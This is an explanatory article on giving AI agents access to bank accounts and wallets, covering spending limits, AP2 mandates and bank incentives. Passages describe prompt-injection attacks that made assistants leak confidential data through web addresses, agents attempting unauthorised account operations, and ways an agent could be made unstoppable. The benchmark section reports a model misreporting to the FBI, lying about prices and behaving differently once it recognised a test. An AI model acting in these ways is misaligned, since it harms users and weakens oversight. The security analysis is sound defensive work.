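An agent with a browser that people think of as read-only can still send information to anyone who runs a website. It doesn't need permission to send email, because its request to open a web page can carry the data. No money moves, and the bank sees only an authorised program reading a balance.

Researchers have shown that such attacks work on real products. In June 2025 the security company Aim Security described EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's email and files. An attacker only had to email an employee. When the employee later asked Copilot a related question, Copilot could follow the attacker's instructions in that email and put confidential information into the address of an image. The employee's browser then loaded the image automatically, which sent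 the information to the attacker. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers.

Three months later another security company, Radware, published a similar attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, which worked if the user had connected the agent to Gmail. The agent itself opened the attacker's web address from OpenAI's servers. The request never passed through the user's computer or their employer's network, so neither would have had a record of the leak. OpenAI had fixed the problem before Radware published the attack.

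Both cases were demonstrations, and neither involved a bank account. They show that this kind of attack is possible, but not how often criminals use it. The design of the connection also affects how much an attacker could gain. Because ChatGPT's financial connection hides full account numbers, a leak from it would mainly help a scammer.

Bad advice from a read-only agent is a less dramatic danger, but it can still lose money. If the agent wrongly reports that the household owes $1,426, someone may pay that amount without noticing the error, which is the same wrong payment an agent with payment authority would have made. If it wrongly reports that there is enough money for the rent, the household may be charged an overdraft fee, a loss that payment authority would not have made any worse.

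A chatbot can give costly advice without access to the customer's money, as Air Canada's did in November 2022. Jake Moffatt asked it about bereavement fares, and it answered that Moffatt could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the discount afterwards, which was against the airline's policy. Moffatt bought the tickets, and Air Canada refused the refund. In February 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, without which it would have been much harder to show where the mistake came from.

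### How much of the difference remains

Read access can cost people money, but payment authority adds a different kind of risk. When an agent pays wrongly, the money leaves at once, without anyone else having to act. Leaked data causes a financial loss only if someone obtains it, uses it and then gets past the bank or deceives the customer. Bad advice causes a loss only if the customer follows it. Each of these steps can fail, and each gives someone a chance to intervene. Giving an agent unlimited payment authority over an account it can already read therefore makes a large, immediate loss considerably more likely.

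Harm from read-only access is also easy to undercount. A wrong payment appears on a statement with a date and an amount, but someone who falls for a scam can rarely find out whether the criminal's information came from an assistant months earlier, a shop hacked the year before or a letter in the bin. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* (2026) mentions experts' warnings about sharing too much with AI, but warnings don't show how often harm occurs. The shortage of known thefts through customers' own read-only agents is only weak evidence that such thefts are rare.

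Banks and customers may weigh the risks of wrong payments and data leaks differently. Customers complain to their bank about wrong payments, and the bank sometimes has to cover them. When data leaks from an assistant that the customer chose, the bank may never learn of it, and the losses may fall on the customer or another company. A bank that considers only its own losses will tend to worry too much about payments relative to leaks.

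Read-only access can be riskier than payment authority. A household that gives an agent a card with a total limit of $100, and access to nothing else, can lose $100. It could lose far more to fraud if a criminal obtained several years of statements and the family's email through an agent that can only read. The case for withholding payment authority is strongest when an agent can move a whole balance through irreversible transfers, and much weaker when it can spend only a small amount.

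## The case that spending limits and signed permissions make payment safe enough

Payment networks and wallet builders mostly accept that an agent will sometimes make mistakes or be tricked. They argue that people can still trust it with money if something outside the language model limits what it can spend. In the expected-loss formula, they are reducing the amount at risk without changing the chance of a wrong payment.

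In September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard built on this idea. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so it treats every agent, including the user's own, as a potential attacker. The agent can ask to buy anything, but ordinary software with fixed rules approves or rejects the payment.

### One purchase under AP2

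AP2 relies on mandates, signed records of what the user allowed the agent to buy and on what conditions. The current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has two kinds. A checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the shop, while a payment mandate covers the money and goes to the companies that handle the payment. Each starts "open", as a list of conditions, and becomes "closed" when the agent ties it to a specific order. Older accounts such as *Agents of Commerce* describe AP2's first version, which had three mandates.

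Suppose a user wants an agent to buy a pair of red or blue running shoes for less than $100 without asking again.

1. The agent repeats back what it has understood and drafts the open mandates. They list the two acceptable shoes, two shops, a maximum price, a card and an expiry date.
2. A "trusted surface", such as a wallet app, shows the user these conditions. This part must not use a language model. The user approves with a fingerprint, and the app signs the mandates. They also name the agent's own cryptographic key, so no other agent can use them.
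3. Four days later one shop cuts the red pair to $89. The agent fills a basket, and the shop sends back a signed description of the order.
4. The agent closes both mandates by signing them with its key. Both contain a hash of the order, a short string that would no longer match if anyone altered the order.
5. The agent sends the payment mandates to a credential provider, which might be the user's digital wallet. The provider checks the signatures, the payee and the amount, then issues a payment token for this purchase, sometimes with the card network's help.
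6. The agent passes the token and the checkout mandates to the shop, which checks that the order is the one it signed and that the shoes are on the user's list.
7. The shop's payment processor checks that the token belongs to this order and charges it. The card issuer approves the charge, the shop and the processor return signed receipts, and the payment then settles like any other card payment.

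If the agent misreads the price and tries to pay $890, the credential provider refuses at step 5. If the agent picks green shoes, the shop should refuse at step 6. Both checks run in ordinary code, so a web page that fools the agent doesn't affect them.

AP2 also has a mode in which the user sees the finished order and signs it directly, which amounts to per-purchase approval.

### Who does the checking

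AP2 shares with each company only the information it needs. The credential provider can tell that the price is under $100, but it doesn't normally see which shoes the agent is buying. The shop does see them, so the company that profits from the sale also checks whether it fits the user's wishes. The Universal Commerce Protocol, a shopping standard that works with AP2, divides the mandates the same way. According to its documentation, the checkout mandate protects the business and the payment mandate protects the funds.

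A careless shop might skip its check and send green shoes. The user could then use the mandates and receipts to prove that green shoes were never on the list, which helps in a dispute but doesn't prevent the purchase.

The protection against using one mandate for several orders is also weaker than it appears, because it depends partly on the company that built the agent. The specification tells the developer to make the agent wait for a rejection before it tries the same mandate on another order, and not to let the language model control this. Credential providers and card networks may reject duplicates, but they don't have to. It would be safer if the company that releases the money enforced the whole limit.

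Some evidence suggests that a spending limit's effectiveness depends on where it is enforced. *Token Budgets* (2026) catalogues 63 incidents in which agents overran their budgets. The money went on running the language models, not on purchases, but the technical problem is similar. Other parts of a program can bypass a cap in the agent's own code, and a cap at one provider doesn't count what the agent spends at another. Similarly, if a household gives its agent two wallets with a $200 limit on each, the agent can spend $400 in total.

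AP2 is not yet a finished standard. Google has donated it to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, whose working groups are still developing it. In early 2026 Mao and colleagues described AP2 as a research proposal without a widely adopted reference implementation. It was designed first for cards, with bank transfers on the roadmap, so it doesn't yet give a bank like JPMorgan a safer way to let an agent send a transfer.

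Card companies also need a way to pass this information to one another. Merchants, issuers and networks don't routinely exchange details of what a consumer asked an agent to do, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). EMVCo, a standards body that the major card networks own, is developing a framework for exchanging these details. McConvey (2026) reports in *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* that the three companies are working to make their separate agent protocols compatible. Until this work is done, a card issuer may see a valid $89 charge from a shoe shop without any information about the colour.

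### Limits on a cryptocurrency wallet

Agents that pay in cryptocurrency often use x402, a protocol that Coinbase started, named after 402, the web status code for "payment required". As *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) describes it, an agent requests something from a server, such as a feed of share prices, and the server replies with a price and payment instructions. The agent signs a payment, usually in a stablecoin, and a service called a facilitator verifies and settles it. The server then sends the data. The agent doesn't need an account with the seller, which makes x402 convenient for purchases of a few cents.

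x402 only handles the payment, so any restriction on what the agent buys has to come from somewhere else. Gong argues that firm limits, such as spending caps and lists of approved payees, belong as close to the wallet as possible, where they still work if the agent's software misbehaves.

A smart account is a wallet that runs as a small program on the blockchain, so the owner doesn't have to give the agent an unlimited private key. The program checks each payment against the owner's rules before sending money. The owner can give the agent a session key, a temporary key that the account accepts only for certain purposes, such as payments under $50 until Friday. Someone who steals the session key can make those payments but can't empty the account.

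Multi-party signing, which Algithami discusses as a defence against key theft, can also enforce limits. For example, the agent, the owner's phone and a security company might each hold a share of the key, and any two could sign a payment together. The company can refuse to sign a payment that breaks the rules. The owner has to trust the company to apply the rules properly, whereas anyone can inspect a smart account's rules on the blockchain.

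A wallet can also simulate a transaction before signing it, by working out what would happen if the blockchain processed it now. This catches payments that would fail or take more from the wallet than the owner expected. It doesn't catch a bad purchase, because a $45 payment to an approved shop for the wrong dog food looks normal in a simulation.

MetaMask, known for its cryptocurrency wallet, combines several of these controls in its Agent Wallet. According to MetaMask's *Architecture*, the hosted version keeps the keys in a protected part of a server that the agent can't reach. The service can simulate each transaction, scan it for known threats and check it against the owner's policy. If the scan flags a transaction or the policy requires approval, the owner must confirm it by phone or email. The owner also chooses how the wallet enforces its policies by selecting Guard Mode or Beast Mode,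 and a rolling limit caps how much can leave the wallet in 24 hours.

MetaMask also covers losses of up to $10,000 a month on eligible transactions that it judged safe, which gives the company a financial reason to make its checks work. Owners can use their own existing key instead of a hosted one, but they then can't use Guard Mode or Beast Mode.

*ERC-8196* (Cronian and Johnson, 2026), a published standard, sets similar rules for wallets on Ethereum, the largest blockchain for programs of this kind. The owner registers a policy for each agent that states which actions the agent may take, which blockchain programs it may and may not deal with, the most it can send at once, and when its permission starts and ends. A daily limit is optional, and the owner can revoke the policy at any time.

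Ethereum's standards site lists ERC-8196 as Final, the last stage of its process, so the standard's text is settled. That status doesn't indicate how many wallets use it. Mao and colleagues listed two related standards for agents, ERC-8004 and ERC-8183, as still in draft or community review in early 2026.

The approved list in ERC-8196 names programs, not people. When an agent pays someone in a stablecoin, it sends a transaction to the stablecoin's program, with the recipient's address inside the transaction's message. An owner who approves that program may think they have approved one payee, but unless the wallet also reads the message, the agent can pay anyone who accepts the stablecoin. The spending cap is also weak for stablecoin payments, because the standard measures it in wei, the smallest unit of Ethereum's own currency, and these payments usually send none of that currency.

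### $200 a week, $50 a payment, five payees

Suppose a household gives its agent a wallet that limits the agent to $50 per payment and $200 a week, and lets it pay only the supermarket, pharmacy, pet shop, phone company and electricity company. The company that runs the wallet enforces these rules.

| What happens | Do the limits stop it? |
|---|---|
| The agent reads a $14.26 phone bill as $142.60 | Yes, because it is over $50 |
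| The agent tries to pay a website that imitates the pharmacy | Yes, because the website is not an approved payee |
| A fault makes the agent reorder $25 of dog food every minute | Only after eight orders |
| The agent orders $45 of the wrong dog food | No |
| The agent adds $15 of things nobody needs to the shopping each week | No |
| The agent tries to pay a correct electricity bill of $142.60 | Yes, although the household wants it to pay |

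These rules are very good at preventing a single large loss. Even if the agent fails completely, the household loses at most $200 that week, and it can then cancel the wallet. Without the limits, the agent could have spent the $2,400 in the bank account and left nothing for the rent.

These controls are much worse at stopping small losses that nobody notices. An unnecessary $15 a week adds up to $780 a year without the agent ever coming near a limit. The most the agent could waste is $10,400 a year, if it spent the full $200 weekly limit every week and the household never checked.

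The limits also don't stop the agent from buying the wrong dog food, since the price and the payee are both allowed. The household has to notice the mistake and ask for a refund. AP2 could prevent this error, because a checkout mandate can name the exact products the agent may buy. But the specification's product list works for only one order, so it suits a one-time purchase such as shoes better than a year of grocery orders.

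The blocked electricity bill is a drawback of the same rules. The household could give the electricity company its own limit. Raising the limit to $150 for every payee would also let the bill through, but it would let the agent make bigger mistakes at the pet shop. If the electricity company accepts part payments, the agent could instead pay $50, $50 and $42.60, in which case the per-payment limit would only add extra steps.

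Such limits have had little testing with real money. *APEX* (Uddin, Mouzam and colleagues, 2026) simulated an agent paying for data, without a real bank, under limits of $10 per request and $100 per day. Across a mixture of normal requests and deliberate abuse, the limits reduced spending from $550 to $400, while the number of blocked requests rose from 40 to 70. The experiment shows that the software applied its caps, but any cap reduces spending if it is low enough. A more useful test would measure how many of the blocked payments the user wanted.

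### Rules that allow too much

Limits work only if someone writes them correctly, and it's easy to make mistakes. Even "$200 a week" is ambiguous. If the allowance resets at midnight on Sunday, the agent can spend $200 on Sunday evening and another $200 on Monday morning. A rolling limit, which counts spending over the previous seven days, prevents this.

Neither AP2 nor ERC-8196 has a ready-made weekly limit. In AP2 a budget applies to the whole life of a mandate, so the household would need to sign a new $200 mandate every week. Setting the mandate's frequency to "weekly" instead would limit the agent to one payment a week. ERC-8196 has an optional daily limit, but a limit of about $28, a seventh of $200, would block every $50 payment, while a limit of $50 would allow $350 a week.

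Confusing units is a more dangerous mistake. AP2's documentation gives the maximum for a single payment in cents, so $50 is 5,000. It doesn't state the unit for a budget, but its example of 1,000.00 looks like dollars. A programmer who used cents for both would enter a $200 budget as 20,000. A wallet that read this as dollars would let the agent spend $20,000, though still no more than $50 at a time. The mistake could affect every customer of an app at once.

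ERC-8196 is similarly easy to misconfigure. Each policy includes a "minimum verification score" that actually works as a maximum, because lower scores mean safer agents and the wallet rejects any agent that scores above the number. Someone who sets it to 80 to allow only very trustworthy agents would instead accept quite risky ones.

Rules that are each sensible can also allow too much when combined. In *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol for agents, a payment goes through if any one of the owner's policies allows it. This lets the owner give each shop a separate limit. But suppose the household adds a holiday rule allowing $500 payments to any travel company, then forgets to delete it. The $50 rule, though still in place, wouldn't stop a $500 hotel booking in November. AESP requires a person to authorise any change that gives the agent more power, but that wouldn't help here, because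 a person authorised the holiday rule.

It also matters what a limit counts. *ActWithin* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to make four payments, of 12, 4, 4 and 4 units. The payer has approved a backup recipient for each payment and allows at most one switch to a backup. The payer then decides to send the 12 units to the backup, but an attacker takes control of the agent before the payment service can confirm that decision.

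A service can restrict switching by capping the total amount that can go to backup recipients. The cap has to be at least 12 units, or the payer couldn't switch the largest payment. The attacker can then send those 12 units to the original recipient, who should no longer get them, and send the three payments of 4 to backups without exceeding the cap. All 24 units go to the wrong people, although every payment has a valid signature. If the service instead allows only one switch, the attacker can misdirect the 12 units and one payment of 4, for a total of 16.

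Zheng and colleagues prove that no rule can do better than 16 if it must allow every plan the payer approved and the service can't tell which one is current. In their larger simulated examples, counting switches reduced the worst possible loss by only about 3% to 17%. The household could also limit the number of payments its agent makes, which would stop a run of forty $5 orders but not four $50 ones.

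### Permission to spend and good judgment

Even perfectly written limits don't answer the objection Shlomit Wagman raised in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (2026), a week after OpenAI launched its wallet. Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School and founder of Integria AI, imagines asking an agent to plan a family holiday for $5,000. The agent books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. It also accepts a counteroffer from the airline's agent that quietly removes the checked bags.

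An agent can book a family a holiday it didn't want even if the agent stays within its budget, all the signatures are valid, and every company delivers what the agent ordered. "Authorization to spend is not authorization to judge," Wagman writes. A signature can prove what the user allowed, but not that the agent understood the user or acted in the user's interest.

AP2's designers accept in their documentation that an agent may choose badly, and they promise only to limit the damage. The disagreement is therefore about whether limiting the damage is enough, which depends a lot on the purchase. A household can live with $45 of the wrong dog food but is much less likely to accept the wrong $5,000 holiday. A lower spending limit wouldn't help with the holiday, because the agent needs about $5,000 to book the right one.

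Wagman describes an agent that needs approval for every purchase as "a faster checkout button" and proposes a more detailed mandate instead. As well as a price limit, it would record the user's priorities, the compromises they would accept and when the agent must check with them, for example "nothing nonrefundable without asking me".

AP2 already partly supports this. Developers can add new kinds of condition to a mandate, and a company that doesn't recognise a condition must treat it as unmet. It can then return an error that brings the user back to approve the order. If a family's mandate required refundable tickets and the airline's software didn't recognise that condition, the airline would ask the family about the order instead of selling them a nonrefundable ticket. A shop can also ask the user to confirm when it isn't sure it can supply what they want.

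This is a good answer to much of the holiday example. Software can easily check whether a ticket is refundable, the flights are on the right dates and the price includes a bag. It could check the distance from the hotel to the beach if the hotel supplied its location. But AP2 requires ordinary code to do the checking, so each preference has to become a test with a definite answer, and "somewhere the children will enjoy" can't. Gong similarly distinguishes checking that a payee is allowed, which a wallet can do, from judging whether it is appropriate, which takes interpretation and sometimes a person.

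The agent also drafts the mandate. If it misunderstands which weekend the family is free, it will write the wrong dates into the conditions. If a parent signs them without looking closely, the booking will pass every later check because it matches the signed dates. Adding more conditions makes the mandate harder to read and gives the agent more reasons to stop and ask, so a very detailed mandate could be almost as much work as approving each purchase.

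A mandate also can't easily control how the agent chooses among options that all meet the conditions. Twenty hotels might be close to the beach and within the budget. Wagman worries that the company behind an agent could one day earn money from merchants through fees or advertising, which would give it a reason to favour some of them. OpenAI takes no cut of wallet purchases at launch, but the family would have trouble noticing if that changed, because any of the twenty hotels would satisfy the mandate they signed.

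## The case that restrictions cost customers more than they protect

A household that keeps its agent away from the bank account avoids the agent's wrong payments but loses whatever the agent would have earned or saved. Critics of the banks' restrictions think households lose more this way than they would from wrong payments. They also point out that banks make money when customers don't move their cash.

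### $390 a year on $10,000

*Is an Agentic Bank Run Coming?* compares the average US checking account, which pays 0.1% a year, with accounts that pay 3.3% to 5.0%. Torsten Sløk, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo Global Management, wrote it in September 2026. He projects that assistants such as Muse could soon move household cash into the higher-paying accounts automatically.

In a year, $10,000 earns $10 at 0.1% interest and $400 at 4%, so moving it to the higher rate gains $390 before tax. Across Sløk's range, the gain is $320 to $490.

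Suppose, as before, that an agent gets one transfer in 1,000 wrong, and that a mistake loses the whole $10,000. The expected loss per transfer is then $10, which leaves the customer $380 better off on average. Leaving the money alone would be better only if the agent failed more than about once in 26 transfers.

The answer changes if the agent still moves the money. The last column below shows the result if the agent can only transfer money between two of the customer's own accounts, so that a mistake costs a $35 overdraft fee.

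| Transfers in a year | Expected loss if a mistake loses everything | Expected loss if a mistake costs $35 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 | $0.04 |
| 12 | about $120 | $0.42 |
| 52 | about $510 | $1.82 |
| 365 | about $3,060 | $12.78 |

About 40 transfers a year cancel the gain if each one puts everything at risk, but even daily transfers cost very little if the agent can only move money between the customer's own accounts. This is a strong argument against treating all transfers alike.

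It is a weaker argument for letting agents act without asking. Nearly all of the $390 comes from the first transfer, which the customer could approve in a minute. Standing permission helps mainly with money that has to be moved repeatedly. If a household's $1,150 for rent sits idle for half of each month, moving it to a 4% account and back earns about $22 a year. That takes 24 transfers, with an expected loss of about $27 if a mistake loses the full amount transferred and $0.84 if it costs an overdraft fee.

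The gain also depends on having idle cash. The household with the electricity bill has $2,400, or about $1,107 after the bill and the rent. Moving all of that would earn $43 a year.

An agent that chases the highest rate can also choose a risky account. Some savings apps are not banks and rely on other companies to place customers' money in one. Synapse, which connected such apps to banks, went bankrupt in 2024. More than 100,000 people lost access to their money, and the bankruptcy trustee could not account for tens of millions of dollars. An extra half percentage point on $10,000 earns $50 a year, which is too little to justify that risk.

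### Late fees, subscriptions and two-cent purchases

Americans paid more than $14 billion in credit card late fees in 2022, according to the CFPB. Agents wouldn't have saved them that whole amount, because some customers had no money to pay with.

Suppose an agent makes ten payments a month for a customer who pays late only because they forget, and it prevents two $30 late fees a year. Under the $100 limit and 80% recovery from the earlier example, its mistakes would cost about $2.40 a year, so the customer gains. With a $20,000 account exposed, the expected loss would be $20 per payment, or $2,400 a year.

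Customers can already avoid most late fees by setting up automatic payments. However, an automatic payment may overdraw the account, whereas an agent with payment authority can check the balance first and wait until after payday. A read-only agent can warn that a bill is due, which provides part of the benefit without payment authority.

Inattentive customers also lose money on unwanted subscriptions. In *Selling Subscriptions* (2023), the economists Liran Einav, Benjamin Klopack and Neale Mahoney used records from a large card network to study ten subscription services. Customers were much more likely to cancel when a replacement card forced them to enter new details. The economists estimated that inattention raised the sellers' revenue by between 14% and more than 200%, depending on the service.

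An agent could stop much of that waste by cancelling subscriptions, which doesn't require payment authority. It needs read access to find the charge and permission to act on the seller's website. It may cancel something the user wanted to keep, but the user can usually subscribe again. A bank can therefore refuse to let agents send money without preventing them from cancelling a gym membership.

The case for standing permission is much stronger for very small purchases. Suppose an agent researching a report needs 500 pieces of data at two cents each, for a total of $10. If a person took a minute to approve each purchase, the approvals would take more than eight hours, worth $125 at the $15 an hour assumed earlier, and nobody would buy data this way. With standing permission to spend from a wallet containing $10, the agent could buy the data without those approvals, and the most the customer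 could lose is $10.

Wallets that let AI agents make purchases already exist. *MoonPay to launch universal AI shopping wallet* (Roberts, 2026) describes PayBox, which the payments company MoonPay launched in July for users of Claude and ChatGPT. Users put money into the wallet and can limit it to purchases under $100 or require a notice before each one. Roberts adds that it was unclear how PayBox would handle mistaken purchases, and that agents still account for a tiny percentage of online commerce. The savings from buying through agents are therefore mostly projected.

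### The banks' cheap deposits

JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. Albu reports that paying 3% on that money would cost the three banks $47 billion a year, close to half of their combined annual earnings.

That is an upper limit, because it assumes the banks would have to pay 3% on every dollar. People and businesses need some of this cash for wages, rent and bills, and some customers would stay anyway. If agents moved a tenth of it, the cost at the same rate would be about $4.7 billion.

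McKinsey's *The end of inertia* identifies deposits and credit cards as the businesses most exposed to agents, since both depend on customers not shopping around. In its base case, $65 billion of banks' net interest income from deposits is at risk worldwide (Mukherjee, 2026, *AI agents are coming for your bank's easy money*). This figure is a projection that includes business deposits, and McKinsey sells advice to banks worried about such losses.

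Sløk warns of a bank run in which agents withdraw money simply because another account pays more, as 财联社 explains. In an ordinary bank run, depositors withdraw because they fear that the bank will fail. Banks use cheap deposits to make loans, so losing a large share of them could affect the wider financial system as well as bank profits.

Wells Fargo's chief executive, Charlie Scharf, dismissed the worry as completely overblown on an October 13 earnings call. He said that higher-rate accounts have long existed and that customers who want one can quickly get one online. Scharf was speaking to investors, whom he had reason to reassure, but history mostly supports him. Open Banker's *Who Does the Agent Work For?* recounts how banks kept their customers after money market funds began competing for deposits in the 1970s, but it describes agents as a much more dangerous threat.

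Scharf's reply shows that a better rate alone doesn't make most people move their deposits, but not what they will do when software handles the comparison, the forms and the transfer. Crosman (2026), in *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say*, expects technical obstacles and depositors' inertia to prevent a mass withdrawal any time soon. Vigna (2026), in *Those sleepy deposits that are 90% of your customers are waking up*, thinks Sløk is premature, but not by much. The restrictions are themselves one of the obstacles to withdrawal, so slow withdrawals while the restrictions last would be weak evidence that Scharf is right.

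The journalist David Sirota gave the angriest response to Sløk. In *Wall Street Just Admitted The Economy Relies On Theft*, Sirota (2026) treats the warning as a confession that the financial system depends on underpaying depositors. "Theft" is too strong a word for an account that customers can leave whenever they like. Banks may also return some of the money they save on interest through cheaper loans or free accounts. If everyone moved their cash, banks might charge more for loans and accounts, and the average customer would then gain less than the $390 that one person gains by moving alone. But it is fair to ask why the least attentive depositors should bear so much of the cost.

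### A motive is not a refutation

Banks clearly have a commercial motive to restrict agents. Albu reports that US lenders have told regulators that agents could move idle deposits into higher-yielding products. That is a good reason to examine the banks' safety claims closely, but it doesn't make the claims false, because banks would have just as much trouble telling agents from thieves at the login page if they earned nothing from deposits.

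Some people who share the concern have no deposits to protect. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, warned in a speech in Milan on November 16 that agents could shorten a bank run to minutes, too fast for banks and supervisors to respond in their usual ways. According to 金融界's *美联储理事Barr称AI智能体或加大未来银行挤兑风险* (2026), he also said that large banks had found agents attempting unauthorised operations in retail accounts. He attributed this finding to the banks, so it is not independent evidence of agents misbehaving.

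Barr's worry about runs mainly concerns the financial system. A customer whose agent withdraws first may do well, while slower depositors and the bank's borrowers suffer. If many agents use similar models, they may also react to the same news at once. EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) reports that Barr raised this problem about traders who rely on a small group of models trained on overlapping data. A restriction could therefore improve financial stability and still cost an individual customer $390 a year.

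Barr is optimistic about AI in the long run and did not ask for a permanent ban. He wants banks to verify that the customer consented to the specific operation, and he wants technical controls on what an agent can do. A transfer to a customer's own savings account could meet those conditions.

Safety and commercial motives would both lead banks to adopt their current rules, so the rules don't show which matters more. Banks let approved software read balances, so an agent can tell customers that they are earning almost no interest. But customers then have to move the money by hand, and many won't. Agents can also pay by card. Card payments are easier to reverse than transfers, and they earn fees for the banks that issue the cards.

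The banks' own agents may be a better test. Schwab is promoting an assistant called Charley while it keeps outside models from moving money, according to 财联社. Bank of America's Erica and Wells Fargo's Fargo, which both predate the current dispute, can help customers make transfers. A bank has a legitimate safety reason to prefer its own assistant, because the bank knows which software is acting, can limit what it does, and can keep the records.

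Banks also have a commercial reason to restrict outside agents. Mukherjee argues that banks that provide agents to corporate clients can keep the relationship and the deposits, while those that leave the job to software companies may lose both. A bank's assistant has little incentive to recommend a rival's 4% account, so a customer allowed to use only that assistant could get poor advice even if the payments are safe.

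If a bank let its own assistant move savings but refused an outside agent that identified itself, had the customer's consent and accepted the same limits, safety would be a much less convincing explanation for the refusal. PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026) reports that the bank has told customers they are responsible for how their agents behave with their money. That puts more of the risk on customers without giving them a safer way to use an agent.

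### What a cryptocurrency wallet makes an agent independent of

Some advocates of cryptocurrency think it could let agents make payments without banks. Anyone can create a cryptocurrency account and send funds without registering or proving their identity, so an agent can too. Allen and colleagues consider this promising for agent payments because fees are low and conventional finance assumes that a human owns each account.

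They are more cautious about whether agents need it. They write that cryptocurrency is not widely used for payments, and that its supporters should measure its benefits over centralised alternatives instead of only showing that such payments are feasible. Mukherjee suggests that agents may prefer cheap state-backed networks such as Brazil's Pix and India's UPI. A cryptocurrency wallet also can't be used to spend $10,000 in a checking account until someone moves the money out of the bank.

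A wallet gives an agent a way to pay that no bank can refuse. Advocates sometimes go further and say that it makes the agent autonomous, but the agent still depends on other things that people control.

| What the agent needs | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|
| Money in the wallet | The owner, who can stop adding funds |
| A language model | A company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, which can close the account |
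| A computer to run on | The owner or a hosting company, which can switch it off |
| Instructions | The owner or developer, who can change them |
| The private key | Often the owner as well as the agent, in which case the owner can move the funds |

Roberts describes PayBox as decentralised because a transaction does not need MoonPay's permission. That makes the agent independent of MoonPay in one respect, but it still depends almost entirely on its user, who funds the wallet, sets its limits and tells the agent what to buy.

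A developer could make an agent more independent by creating its private key inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer chip that can hide data and programs from other software on the machine. Nobody, including the developer, could then read the key. The agent could run a model with downloadable weights, earn cryptocurrency by selling a service, and use it to rent computers from several hosting companies, so switching off one computer would not stop the agent.

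Allen and colleagues name "unstoppable autonomous agents" among the dangers of combining AI with cryptocurrency, and they leave it to research to determine which of these threats are realistic. An unstoppable agent would need more than a wallet. Someone would also have to deliberately give up the key, and the agent would have to keep earning enough to pay for its computers. A household that puts $50 in a wallet for its agent hasn't given up the key or set the agent up to support itself, and it can still turn the agent off.

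## How often agents make costly mistakes when nobody is attacking them

The error rate of one payment in 1,000 used earlier was an assumption, and public evidence doesn't yet provide a measured rate to replace it. The evidence comes from simulated businesses, some small real shops and a few accidents, and these sources involve different kinds of mistake.

| Mistake | What it could look like with the electricity bill |
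|---|---|
| Misunderstanding the request | Asked to "sort out the electricity", the agent changes supplier, when the household only wanted the bill paid |
| Choosing badly | Asked to find a cheaper supplier, the agent picks one that costs more in winter |
| Entering a wrong amount or payee | The agent sends $1,426 instead of $142.60 |
| Exceeding its authority | Told to ask before spending more than $200, the agent pays a $310 bill in two parts without asking |

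These categories overlap. The agent that split the $310 bill may have misunderstood the household and applied the limit to each payment.

### A simulated year with a vending machine

The best-known test of agents in business is Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, in which a language model runs a simulated vending machine for a year. The model starts with $500 in simulated money and pays a fee of $2 a day. It finds wholesalers online, orders from them by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. If it fails to pay the fee for more than ten days in a row, the run ends early. Otherwise, its score is the money in its account at the end of the year. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, which gives the model many chances to make mistakes.

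Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs published the first version of Vending-Bench, which tests whether models can run a simulated vending machine business, in early 2025. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, turned $500 into an average net worth of about $2,200. But every model had some runs that failed, often because the model forgot an order or misread a delivery date. In one run, Claude decided to close the business, then reported the $2 daily fee to the FBI as a crime when the charges continued.

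The second version is harder in some ways because suppliers may overcharge, deliver late or go out of business, and customers can demand refunds at any time. Andon Labs also gave the models better tools for notes and reminders and simplified the scoring, so scores from the two versions aren't directly comparable.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports these results from September:

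| Model | Developer | Average balance after one year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | $11,182 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | $10,537 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $9,235 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | $5,422 |
| Grok 4.3 | xAI | $35 |

Models have improved quickly. Grok 4.3 lost almost all of its $500, while Grok 4.7 made about $10,000. But newer models don't always do better, and Claude Opus 5.5 earned less than Opus 5. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000, four times GPT-6 Astra's balance. Andon Labs calculated that figure rather than having a person take the test.

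A final balance combines thousands of decisions, so it doesn't show how often a model pays the wrong amount. A model could pay every supplier correctly and still do badly because it stocked the wrong drinks, or it could make one terrible payment and recover by the end of the year. The scores are still good evidence that the best models can manage a small budget for a year without ruining the business.

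In its September results, Andon Labs counts a false price given to a supplier as a lie only if the model had the true price in front of it or deliberately made up a figure. It needs this rule because models "misremember prices all the time". A model that misremembers a price while haggling may do no harm, but one that fills in a payment amount from memory could send the wrong sum. The wallet or payment software should therefore take the amount from the invoice or the shop's signed order, as AP2 does.

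According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2, the newest Claude model, ranked only 12th in November. It had recognised the test and recalled details from the paper about it. When a supplier went bankrupt, it took this for a trap. It haggled weakly and placed only small orders, so it missed the wholesale discount. A test that the model recognises can't show whether it would be bolder or just as timid with real money.

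### Shops with real customers

Andon Labs and Anthropic have also let agents run real shops. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small shop in the company's San Francisco office run by a version of Claude. In the first phase, in spring 2025, the shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to less than $800 in roughly a month.

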